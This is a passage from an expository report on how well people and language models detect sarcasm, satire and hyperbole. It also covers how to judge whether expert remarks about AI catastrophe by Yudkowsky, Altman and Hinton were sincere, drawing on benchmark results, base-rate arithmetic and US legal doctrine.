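Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is less informative when sarcasm is rare. The readers judged 383 of the 459 tweets correctly, or 83%, but someone who called every tweet sincere would have judged 81% correctly.

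The detectors did much worse than the readers. Oprea and Magdy rebuilt the best published detectors and reproduced their reported scores on older datasets, with F1 as high as 0.874 on tweets labeled by hashtag. On tweets labeled by the people who wrote them, the best detector had an F1 of 0.364, with a precision of 0.236 and a recall of 0.793. Flagging every tweet as sarcastic would have given an F1 of about 0.32.

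### How well people do

Readers who caught 70% of the sarcasm and wrongly flagged 13% of the sincere tweets are not obviously bad at detecting sarcasm, but Kruger and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, found lower scores when they compared writing with speech. In one experiment, people sent each other sarcastic and serious statements, either by email or as voice recordings. Senders expected recipients to recognize the intended tone about 78% of the time either way. Recipients were right about 73% of the time with voice recordings and 56% of the time with email. Random guessing would have given 50%.

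Kruger and colleagues attribute the senders' overconfidence to egocentrism. A writer "hears" the sarcasm while typing and finds it hard to imagine a reader who doesn't. An expert who posts a deadpan line about the end of the world is probably in the same position and may see no need to mark it as a joke.

Knowing the writer doesn't seem to help much. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You’re Joking*, Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger found that people were bad at judging the emotional tone of emails from both friends and strangers. Some mistook a friendly joke for hostility, and others mistook a sarcastic jibe for praise.

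A detector that works only from text can't be expected to come close to 100% accuracy, because some of the information it needs isn't in the text. When a detector does score that high, the test was probably easier than real conversation.

### From trained detectors to prompts about intent

Early detectors were small neural networks trained only on labelled examples. From about 2019, researchers instead *fine-tuned* models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, by training them a little further on labelled sarcasm. Once chatbots arrived, researchers could ask one whether a text was sarcastic without training it for the task.

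Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *SarcasmBench*, compared these approaches on six datasets, using eleven large language models and a set of smaller fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models did better overall. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the prompted models, clearly outperformed RoBERTa on remarks from online debates, with an F1 of 0.796 against 0.699. It did worse on a successor to the iSarcasm data, also labelled by the people who wrote the texts, scoring 0.523 against 0.635. Part of that second gap may come from inconsistent scoring. RoBERTa's accuracy there was too low to fit its precision and recall if those describe sarcastic texts alone, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues averaged RoBERTa's scores over both classes but reported GPT-4 Turbo's for the sarcastic class alone.

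GPT-4's scores on that dataset correspond to catching 34 of 38 sarcastic texts and wrongly flagging 58 of 261 sincere ones. Almost two thirds of the texts it flagged were therefore sincere.

Smaller models were erratic. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B flagged nearly all 299 texts as sarcastic. With two examples, it caught only 3 of the 38 sarcastic ones. A developer who tested only one of those prompts would misjudge which way the model errs.

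Asking the models to reason step by step also worked less well than showing them a couple of examples. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people recognize sarcasm all at once, by intuition. Yao, Zhang and colleagues took up the same idea in *Is Sarcasm Detection a Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, describing human understanding of sarcasm as integrating linguistic, contextual and emotional cues. These results are from models of 2024 and earlier, so they don't show whether reasoning helps today's models, which have had far more training in it.

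Fine-tuned models also did better in other comparisons. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, tested models on a balanced set of Reddit comments about politics. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model reached an F1 of 0.83, which they describe as comparable to average human performance, while a GPT-4 model that they only prompted reached 0.75. Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, found that a small fine-tuned model reached 84% accuracy on Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, and beat four open language models.

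However, a fine-tuned detector's advantage doesn't carry over well to other kinds of text, because the detector learns how one community jokes and how one group of labellers judged those jokes. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) reports that most detectors trained on one dataset did poorly on others with different domains, styles and sources of labels. A detector trained on political arguments on Reddit may therefore misclassify remarks by AI researchers on a podcast, and nobody would know until someone labelled a few hundred podcast remarks.

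Later prompts try to make up for this by directing the model's attention to the speaker. In *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2025) had models work out what a text implies, consider its context, and reflect on mismatches before giving a verdict. An extension also retrieves background information. *The Register Gap* (2026) credits this line of work with gains of up to 9.87% in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sarcastic and sincere texts. The same paper describes how switching from Standard English to Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm in Nigerian public debate, a cue that English-only datasets miss.

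A prompt that asks a model to consider whether a speaker is being ironic still needs testing on sincere remarks. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that this kind of prompt improved models' understanding of ironic remarks but worsened their understanding of sincere ones.

### Synthetic sarcasm and human speech

Labelled sarcasm is expensive, so researchers have started using language models to write it. In *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) found that models achieved near-perfect accuracy on synthetic examples but did no better than random guessing on sarcasm from human speech.

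Mahato and colleagues examined the models' internal states, measured how predictable the texts were, and intervened in the models to see what caused their answers. They concluded that the models had taken a shortcut by relying on a statistical signature of machine-written text, which tends to have lower *entropy* than human text, meaning that each word is easier to predict from the ones before it. This signature can separate sarcastic from sincere examples only if it differs between the two groups, for instance because a model wrote one group and people wrote the other. Human speech lacks this signature, and the models had learned little else about sarcasm that they could use.

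Detectors can also learn shortcuts from real data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that detectors of sarcasm and fake news in three languages had learned to rely on text length. Researchers typically train on 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%, which can't reveal this problem because if sarcastic texts are shorter in the whole dataset, they are shorter in both parts. The paper recommends testing on at least one other dataset and checking that the detector still works on texts whose length doesn't indicate the answer.

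Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*. They wrote two versions of each of 56 short stories that end with a remark by one of the characters. The remark is the same in both versions, but the events make it sincere in one and sarcastic in the other. Sometimes changing a single word was enough, such as "slowly" to "quickly". They asked about both the events and what the character meant, for a total of 448 tasks. On the questions about sarcasm, GPT-4 was right 85% of the time, OpenAI's o3 93% and people 92%. The human group was small and its members weren't native speakers, so the comparison with people is rough.

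The two results are compatible because the tests require different skills. In the stories, the remark is identical in both versions, so its wording and length can't reveal whether it is sarcastic. The plot gives the reader all the facts needed to see that the remark can't be sincere, as if someone had told the Denver dispatcher about the blizzard before the driver called. People seldom state those facts when they speak, and a model that is good at comparing a remark with stated facts can still do badly without them. The stories also draw on published psychology experiments, so the models may have met similar ones in training, which could have raised their scores.

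An expert's joke in a transcript is harder to detect than one in a story because the transcript rarely includes a statement of what the speaker really believes. If an expert says AI will end the world, a tool can supply some of the missing context, such as the interviewer's question, but not whether the claim is true.

### Satirical news

Satire adds a difficulty because a satirical article invents events to comment on real ones. A reader has to notice that the article is satire and then work out which real events it is about.

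Early chatbots often failed to notice satire. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) includes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT saw 100 headlines, half from the satirical site The Onion and half from HuffPost. It mistook 22 of the 50 Onion headlines for serious news (precision 0.80, recall 0.56). Models trained on such headlines were 85 to 90% accurate on the fuller dataset, but telling two publications apart partly means learning their house styles. A tool with access to the web address can more easily check it against a list of satirical sites.

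Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, tested how well models explain satire once they are told that an article is satirical. They collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian equivalent. Each model could search the web, and had to name the real event, person or phenomenon behind the article and explain how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded both answers from 1 to 5.

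Four small open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 for naming the target of the satire. About half of their answers got the lowest grade, often because they restated an article's inventions as fact. For an Onion story about a man who is disappointed to reach the bottom of an ice cream carton, a model named the fictional man as the real subject. For a Betoota story about a woman who announces that she will read 20 books this year, a model made up a follower count and a job in recruitment for her. Another story jokingly treated Canada as a plucky outsider winning its first Winter Olympic gold. The model correctly identified the real skier and medal but accepted that Canada was a struggling nation.

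OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.1 and 4.5 on the same task, mostly without searching. Gupta and colleagues ran them on only 100 articles, all from Betoota, so their scores don't cover The Onion. Still, the gap is large, most likely because the bigger models had learned more about the people and events in the news. A summarizer built on a small, cheap model may lack that knowledge.

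A model can explain satire better while getting the facts wrong. Gupta and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the literary idea of an *unreliable narrator*, whose account readers learn to distrust. It told the model to identify what the narrator presents, what the writer believes, and how the gap produces the satire. Explanation grades rose in 16 of 17 comparisons. For the story about the 20 books, the explanation's grade rose from 2 to 5, but the grade for identifying the real target fell from 3 to 1 because the model invented a biography. Much of the improvement also had nothing to do with narrators. A prompt with the same four steps but no literary vocabulary did better in seven of eight comparisons, and the judge may simply have favored longer answers.

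The grades are uncertain because they all come from a single AI judge, which had no reference material for checking claims about recent events. To check the grades, three of the researchers graded 50 answers from one of the small models. They agreed well on naming the target, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.36 for the quality of explanations, and slightly below zero for whether the model had described the article's surface story correctly. The judge was also stricter, giving those answers an average of 1.98 for the target, compared with 2.70 from the researchers. The finding that small models confuse fiction with fact is therefore fairly secure, but the rankings of explanations are much less so.

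### Exaggeration

Troiano, Strapparava and colleagues (2018) introduced the first hyperbole dataset, HYPO, in *A Computational Exploration of Exaggeration*. It contains 709 exaggerated sentences that they found on the web and checked with online workers. Each comes with a paraphrase that drops the exaggeration and another sentence that uses the same words literally, so a detector can't succeed just by memorizing phrases.

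HYPO is too small to train a large model, so *MOVER* (2021) introduced two extensions, HYPO-L and HYPO-XL. It used a detector trained on HYPO to search a large collection of text for more hyperbole. HYPO-L contains the results that were checked by hand, with 1,007 exaggerated sentences and 2,219 others. HYPO-XL contains 17,862 sentences that the detector labelled as hyperbole, without a human check.

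*A Comparative Study of Hyperbole Detection Methods* (Gargova, Grigorova and Mitkov, 2025) tests several kinds of detector on 720 sentences, half of them hyperbole, from the three datasets.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no examples | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
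| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with examples | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report higher scores in *Enhancing Hyperbole and Metaphor Detection with Their Bidirectional Dynamic Interaction*. Their method has a language model describe the emotion in a sentence, identify any comparison it makes, decide whether it is a metaphor, and then use those answers to judge whether it exaggerates. F1 reached 0.908 on HYPO and 0.793 on HYPO-L, compared with 0.798 and 0.691 for a plain prompt. Just asking the model to think step by step also beat the plain prompt, but by less. This differs from the SarcasmBench result, perhaps because exaggeration is easier than sarcasm to analyze in steps.

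These scores would probably be lower on forecasts about AI. The clearest problem is with the hand-written rules, which look for superlatives, words such as "million" and "billion", and extreme stretches of time such as "forever". People who sincerely expect a catastrophe use all of these. The better detectors don't rely on a fixed list, but they too judge single sentences without information about who wrote them. That is enough to recognize "I'm so hungry I could eat a horse" as hyperbole, but not to tell whether a sentence about AI killing billions of people is sincere.

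Experts also exaggerate when they describe their own work. In *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and colleagues (2026) had four researchers judge whether adjectives such as "novel", "robust" and "groundbreaking" were hype in sentences from funded grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers had written guidelines but at first agreed only modestly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.30 to 0.52 between pairs, and rose to between 0.94 and 0.96 after a discussion.

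Most of that rise came from settling what counts as hype. The rules count "unparalleled results" as hype, for example, even if the results are unparalleled, because the judges were assessing the language, not the facts. They labelled 917 of the final 1,270 sentences as hype. A tool that treated hype as evidence of insincerity would flag most of these sentences, including many that are true.

### Flagging jokes among a thousand expert remarks

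Most of these tests probably contain far more jokes than real collections of expert opinion do. About half of the items in HYPO's test sets and the political Reddit comments are non-literal. *The Adjustment of Complexity on Sarcasm Processing in Chinese* cites much lower figures for everyday life, about 8% for conversations between two friends and 7.4% for emails to friends. Experts answering questions about their own field presumably joke even less.

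Suppose a tool collects 1,000 expert remarks, of which 30 are jokes. Its detector catches 80% of the jokes and wrongly flags 10% of the sincere remarks. These numbers are invented, but the error rates would be respectable for any detector in this section.

| | Jokes | Sincere remarks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

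Only 24 of the detector's 121 flags on the 1,000 expert remarks are correct, for a precision of about 20% and an F1 of 0.32. The same detector would score much higher on a test set with 500 jokes and 500 sincere remarks. It would flag 400 of the jokes and 50 of the sincere remarks, for a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.84.

The reason is the same as with the unknown researcher who said "99%". Before the detector runs, the odds that a remark is a joke are 30 / 970, or about 0.03. The detector is eight times as likely to flag a joke as a sincere remark (80% against 10%), so a flag raises the odds to about 0.25, or a probability of 20%. If 80 of the 1,000 remarks were jokes, as in talk between friends, 41% of the flags would be right, and if 300 were, as on a rowdy podcast, 77% would be.

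Measured error rates give a worse result than the invented ones. At the rates GPT-4 Turbo showed on authors' labels, the tool would flag about 27 of the 30 jokes and about 216 sincere remarks, so only 11% of its flags would be right. Hiring people to read the same sentences without context would not help much. At the rates measured in the iSarcasm experiment, human readers would flag 21 jokes and 130 sincere remarks. Newer models will do better than GPT-4 Turbo, but for even half of its flags to be correct, a detector that catches 80% of the jokes must wrongly flag no more than about 2.5% of sincere remarks.

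If the tool deletes everything that the detector flags, it removes 24 jokes and 97 sincere opinions. This would matter less if the false flags were spread evenly across all opinions, but they are likely to fall on remarks that sound extreme. Suppose 50 of the 970 sincere remarks put the chance of catastrophe above one half, and 30 of the 97 false flags are among those 50. Deletion then cuts the share of such pessimists among the sincere remarks from 5.2% to 2.3%. The summary would make experts seem calmer than they are, and readers could not tell from it that the deletions were the cause.

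Flagging exaggeration without deleting it can still do harm if a model treats the flag as an instruction. Gupta and colleagues had a model mark each sentence of a satirical article as real or exaggerated before the main model read it. Grades for naming the satire's real target fell in 14 of 16 comparisons, apparently because the main model ignored sentences marked as exaggerated even when they referred to real events.

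A flag is still useful for deciding which remarks to check. Checking the 121 flagged remarks takes about an eighth of the work of checking all 1,000, and a careful check could keep the 97 sincere ones, so that the only errors left are the six jokes the detector missed. The check has to use something besides the wording, such as the expert's record, because the detector has already used the wording.

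## Evidence about the speaker: provocation, advocacy and deniable jokes

A provocation or a sales pitch can use exactly the same words as a sincere forecast, so a remark and all the text around it may not show whether the speaker believes it. A summarizing tool can get more evidence from when and where the speaker made the remark, what else they have written and done, and what they stood to gain. None of this evidence is conclusive, and some of it is weaker than it looks.

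### What each kind of evidence can show

The date and venue of a remark are the easiest evidence to check, and they indicate what sort of remark to expect. Matthew Barnett posted *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology* on 1 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI risk. The post is labelled "April Fool's" and "Humor", and its title plays on an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky had published in *Time* three days earlier. But people sometimes write seriously on 1 April or speak loosely in serious settings. An interviewer who presses for a number may get one that the speaker wouldn't defend. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he wasn't confident in it and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are.

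Longer writings are usually better evidence of what a speaker believes. Someone who argues for a view over several pages has had time to reconsider it and must give reasons and conditions that a reader can compare with the remark. But views change, so an essay from 2015 is weak evidence about a remark from 2026, and an essay can also be advocacy.

If a speaker repeats a claim for years, it probably wasn't a passing mood or a slip, but it may be a habit. Yudkowsky complains that p(doom) now functions as "some sort of weird astrological sign", meaning a badge of identity, which people can keep using without thinking about it. Repetition is better evidence that the speaker means the claim when the audiences differ, and the best evidence when one of them won't like it.

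Even a bet may not show what someone believes, although the risk of losing money gives people a reason to be honest. Yudkowsky made one with the economist Bryan Caplan, who set out the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he puts the chance of doom by then at 50%, since he expects to repay 200 × 0.5 = $100. But someone who expected no catastrophe could accept the same terms as a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Yudkowsky also told Caplan that the idea came from a humorous thought about exploiting Caplan's long winning streak, and that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. A tool that recorded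 the bet as "50% by 2030" would be treating something close to a joke as a forecast.

Other acts that take serious commitment are harder to explain away. According to The New Republic, Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023, after more than a decade there, to warn the public about AI. In 2025, Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, which someone who sincerely wanted to destroy technology would be unlikely to do. Acts like these show which way a person leans, but not whether someone who resigned in alarm puts the risk at 5% or 50%.

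Only the speaker knows what they meant by a remark, but they also have a reputation to protect when they clarify it later. A clarification is more credible if it came before anyone complained or before events proved the remark wrong.

Critics look first at what the speaker gains, but this proves little on its own. Alarm can sell books and attract donations, and reassurance can sell software, so almost everyone with a public opinion on AI has some motive for it. A statement against the speaker's own interests is better evidence of what they believe. US courts normally exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception when the person is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to their own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A summarizer can likewise give extra weight to a chief executive's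 statement when it is bad for the company's share price.

### A sincere post on April Fools' Day

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. On 1 April 2022 he published a LessWrong post whose title announced a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity wasn't going to learn how to make advanced AI safe in time, so people should stop expecting to survive and try to improve the odds a little, which would at least make for a more dignified end. He proposed that a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, and remarked that doubling the current chance would only take it from 0% to 0%. In the last section an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, and when the reader asks which view of the world to adopt, he advises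 them to work out what is true.

Other evidence suggests that Yudkowsky meant the post seriously, though someone who had only the date, the title and that answer could reasonably take it for a joke. Soon after the post appeared, a colleague explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky approved, that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. The post also argued against lying to people about how much hope there was, which would be odd in a hoax. Yudkowsky had already called the situation incredibly grim, and talked of dying with more dignity, in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021. Two months after the post, he published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which was not presented as a joke. Three years after the post, MIRI (2025) still described trends in the field as "increasingly pointing to disaster", and MIRI had by then changed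 its strategy to focus on explaining its views to the public.

Some invented numbers show how such evidence combines. Suppose that four out of five startling posts on the forum on 1 April are jokes, so the odds start at 4 to 1 in favor of a joke. Suppose also that the author has made the same argument in earnest within the past year in 60% of cases where the post is sincere and 2% where it's a joke. Finding the earlier discussion then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 60 / 2 = 30, which makes them 30 to 4, or a probability of 88%. If an author-approved explanation like the colleague's is fifteen times as likely after a sincere post, the odds rise to about 112 to 1. Multiplying this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but here they overlap somewhat because they all depend on the same man. Even so, it's hard to see how the probability of sincerity could be much below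 95%.

That confidence doesn't extend to the number. The colleague said the "0%" wasn't strictly literal and put it down to Yudkowsky's usual colloquial style. When another LessWrong member later blamed the post for the popularity of p(doom), Yudkowsky insisted that it "at no point tried to give an absolute number". So the post is evidence that Yudkowsky thinks survival very unlikely, but not that he puts the risk at 100%.

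It would also be a mistake to attribute the view to MIRI as a whole just because its name is in the title. In 2021 the same colleague had asked researchers how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The five MIRI staff who replied said 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98%. These are all high, but only the last two are close to the near-certainty Yudkowsky is known for.

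### Altman's great companies

Sam Altman's 2015 quip that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime, has been reported in several versions. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a fuller wording than the original news report, quoting Altman as saying that AI will "probably, most likely, sort of" bring about the end of the world. "Probably" and "most likely" point to a high probability, but people don't attach "sort of" to an estimate of human extinction. The string of qualifiers sounds more like comic timing, and TechRadar writes that he "joked".

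Linternaute's *L'IA mènera probablement à la fin du monde* (2026) also drops the "sort of" when it translates the quip into French. It wrongly says that Altman had just founded OpenAI, which he founded about six months later. The timing matters for judging what he stood to gain. In June 2015 he was an investor in startups of every kind, speaking at a conference run by one of his successes, Airbnb, so he had a business interest in "great companies" but no AI laboratory of his own to promote. Linternaute still sensibly reads the quip as both a warning and a hope, and says that nobody should take it literally.

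The rest of the interview supports the same reading. Weinberger reported that Altman made several punchy claims that day, including that the whole economy was in a "mega-bubble" and a "collective delusion". Altman also complained that people are more sensitive to "theatrical extreme risk" than to slow, boring risk, although he was talking about nuclear power.

His longer writing makes the literal reading less absurd than it first seems. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, from earlier that year, he found it extremely hard to believe that superhuman machine intelligence wasn't very likely to arrive at some point. On whether humans could survive it, he wrote, "It may not be possible." If "very likely" means 90%, he would have had to put the chance of extinction, given such a machine, above 56% (0.5 / 0.9) to mean the quip literally. "May not be possible" is compatible with an estimate that high,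 but also with one of 10%.

He has kept voicing both halves since then. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* compares two interviews he gave to the same reporter. In the first he said that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", and in the second that there had never been a better time to start a company. Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) reports that he considers no gamble with humanity acceptable and would defy his investors if he had to stop development. He called OpenAI's planned share sale "ill-timed" given the safety concerns, and said it wouldn't happen before 2027. He gives something up by delaying the sale, so the remark is a little more credible than a general statement of concern, though sounding responsible also helps a company that regulators are watching. TechRadar notes private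 concerns that a rush to release products had compromised OpenAI's commitment to safety.

The evidence favors reading the quip as a joke that combines two attitudes Altman really held, worry about AI and enthusiasm for the businesses it would create. He was almost certainly worried, because he had published an essay about it. There is perhaps a 90% chance that he was joking about the probability. We don't know what probability he had in mind in 2015, and a summarizer shouldn't supply one.

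### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that neither of the eminent AI researchers on stage with him, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected.

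Hinton repeated the claim to people who had reason to dislike it. In *AI versus MD*, Mukherjee (2017) quotes him comparing radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The comparison is a joke, but Hinton follows it immediately with the five-year forecast, adding, "It might be ten years." He said he had told a hospital the same thing and that it "did not go down too well".

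Mukherjee's article also contains a qualification that many readers missed. *Interesting New Yorker article about Deep-Learning, Medicine and Radiology* (IDWick, 2017), a thread among radiologists on an online forum, opens with the coyote passage. Another member objected that this was the most "sky is falling" portion and posted a later one, in which Mukherjee writes that Hinton "now qualifies the provocation". Hinton said there that radiologists would move from perceptual work that a well-trained pigeon could probably do to work that needed more thought. A third member had meanwhile taken the advice at face value and repeated a call to slash the number of training places.

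Later accounts mostly dropped Hinton's qualifications. Fortune (2026) turned "might be ten years" into "10 at most". Knowable Magazine says he predicted that computers would *replace* radiologists within five years, which is a stronger claim than that software would outperform them. A tool that used only these versions would attribute to him a more extreme forecast than he made.

The forecast went badly. Gans reports that US residency programs offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

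Hinton's 2017 qualification makes that more believable, because he offered it when the five years had barely begun. Without it, that would look like a convenient retreat from a failed prediction. His prediction also held up fairly well on the narrower reading. Knowable Magazine describes AI as matching or exceeding doctors' performance, although Gans, drawing on an essay by Deena Mousa, points out that most radiology models detect a single condition in a single type of image.

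Gans also separates Hinton's prediction, which was about machines reading images and lay within his expertise, from his prescription, which depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators work. A summary should treat the two differently as well. The prediction was almost certainly a sincere forecast, stated with more certainty than he could justify. Hinton worked for Google and had spent his career on deep learning, so he stood to gain from promoting it, but he said the same thing to several audiences and has never claimed to have been joking. The forecast was wrong, but that isn't evidence that he didn't mean it. The prescription was partly a provocation, and it is much less clear how far he expected medical schools to act on it.

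### Rhetorical hyperbole and puffery in US courts

American judges regularly have to decide whether a remark was a factual claim or just strong language. In *Greenbelt Cooperative Publishing Association v. Bresler* (1970), a property developer sued a small Maryland newspaper for reporting that people at city council meetings had called his negotiating position "blackmail". A jury awarded him damages, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict. The Court reasoned that the articles had set out what he was asking the city for, so even a careless reader would have seen that the word was "rhetorical hyperbole, a vigorous epithet" and not an accusation of a crime.

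*Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) had the opposite outcome. After a brawl at a school wrestling match, a sports columnist wrote that everyone who had been there knew the coach had lied under oath about it. The newspaper argued that this was opinion. The Supreme Court refused to protect statements just for being opinions, since "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can damage Jones as much as the bare accusation. It ruled against the newspaper because the language wasn't loose or figurative enough to show that the writer wasn't seriously accusing the coach of perjury, and because the accusation was specific enough to be proved true or false.

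Lower courts often use four factors from *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), a federal appeals case about a newspaper column on a Marxist professor: the ordinary meaning of the words, whether they can be verified, the rest of the article, and the wider setting, including what readers expect from that kind of writing. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a criminal threat case, the Supreme Court also considered the listeners' reaction. A young man at a rally had said that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court called this political hyperbole, partly because it depended on a condition he swore would never be met, and partly because the crowd had laughed.

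Securities law has a similar doctrine for optimism. Investors can sue over a false statement only if it was *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Courts dismiss vague optimism, such as a company's claim to be "well positioned for growth", as *puffery* that nobody relies on. In *Eisenstadt v. Centel* (1997), Judge Richard Posner added that where everyone exaggerates, listeners discount whatever they hear, so a seller who tells the plain truth will mislead them. A researcher who gives a careful estimate in a field full of promoters can mislead people in the same way.

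The Supreme Court set a separate rule for forecasts and beliefs in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over them. The Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement just because it turns out wrong. A speaker can still be liable if they didn't hold the opinion, if it contained a false fact, or if leaving out something about its basis made it misleading to a reasonable investor.

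Much of this would transfer to a summarizer. It can apply the *Milkovich* test of whether a remark is specific enough to verify, which Hinton's five-year prediction passes and Altman's remark about the end of the world doesn't. The summarizer can also check recordings for laughter, which a transcript of the words alone would miss. It can separate what a speaker believes from the facts they offer in support, as in *Omnicare*, so that a sincere belief with a poor basis isn't reported as an expert finding.

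An AI system can also judge a sentence piece by piece. In 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that he had rounded the price up to $420 partly because the number is slang for marijuana and he thought his girlfriend would find it funny. The joke in the price didn't excuse the claim about the funding, and Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, though investors who sued him separately over the tweet lost before a jury in 2023.

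An aggregator shouldn't copy two features of the legal tests. Courts in defamation cases consider what a reasonable reader would understand, while an aggregator needs to establish what the speaker believed, and reasonable readers of claims about AI risk disagree about which are absurd. Judges also deliberately lean towards calling doubtful remarks hyperbole, because they would rather let some false accusations go unpunished than frighten people out of speaking. An aggregator with the same bias would report sincere warnings as rhetoric.

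### "I was only joking"

Grice observed that speakers can cancel an implied meaning, which also lets them disown one they intended once it has caused trouble. Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee explain in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008) why speakers benefit from planning for this. A driver who openly offers a police officer a bribe goes free if the officer is corrupt but faces arrest if the officer is honest. A veiled offer, such as suggesting that they could perhaps settle the matter here, still works on the corrupt officer but leaves the honest one with too little evidence for an arrest. The veiled offer is the driver's best choice when they don't know whether the officer is corrupt.

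A joke can let a speaker express a view deniably to a mixed audience. People who share the view hear agreement, and the speaker can tell anyone who objects that it was only a joke. Some groups do this on purpose. A style guide for the neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer, leaked to HuffPost in 2017, instructed writers to keep outsiders from knowing whether they were joking. An expert who wants to suggest an extreme forecast without committing to it can also claim to have been joking, and so can a survey respondent who gives an expressive answer.

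Audiences make it easier for speakers to claim they were joking, because listeners interpret a remark in line with their own views. For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a comedian who then played a blustering conservative pundit. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

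But many people who say they were joking are telling the truth. In 2010 a British man named Paul Chambers, annoyed that snow had closed his local airport, tweeted that he would blow it "sky high" if it didn't reopen. A court convicted him of sending a menacing message, and he lost his job. The High Court overturned the conviction in 2012, because people who read the tweet would have seen that it wasn't a threat. A rule that ignored explanations given after the fact would have ignored his.

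Humor can also hide sincere statements. Bradford Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer, in *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures* (2019), found that when people revealed something unflattering about themselves in a funny way, observers thought it less true and less important than when they said it seriously. If that carries over to forecasts, listeners will underrate a real fear that an expert expresses as a joke.

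Critics can likewise dismiss a sincere warning as theatre. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* describes people who think human-level AI is far off and therefore see warnings about it as a service to "corrupt Silicon Valley hucksters". Some warnings probably do serve that purpose. But inferring insincerity from motive alone would discredit every warning from inside the industry, and every reassurance too, so it can't show which speakers mean what they say.

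Someone who was joking can usually say what they really think, and that answer should match what they wrote before the controversy. Yudkowsky's colleague could list which parts of the post were jokes, and the rest agreed with years of other writing. A speaker who says "only joking" but declines to give a serious view has withdrawn a forecast without replacing it. A summarizing tool may then have no underlying view to report, because some people who joke about the end of the world have never decided how likely they think it is.

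## How surveys handle joking and expressive answers

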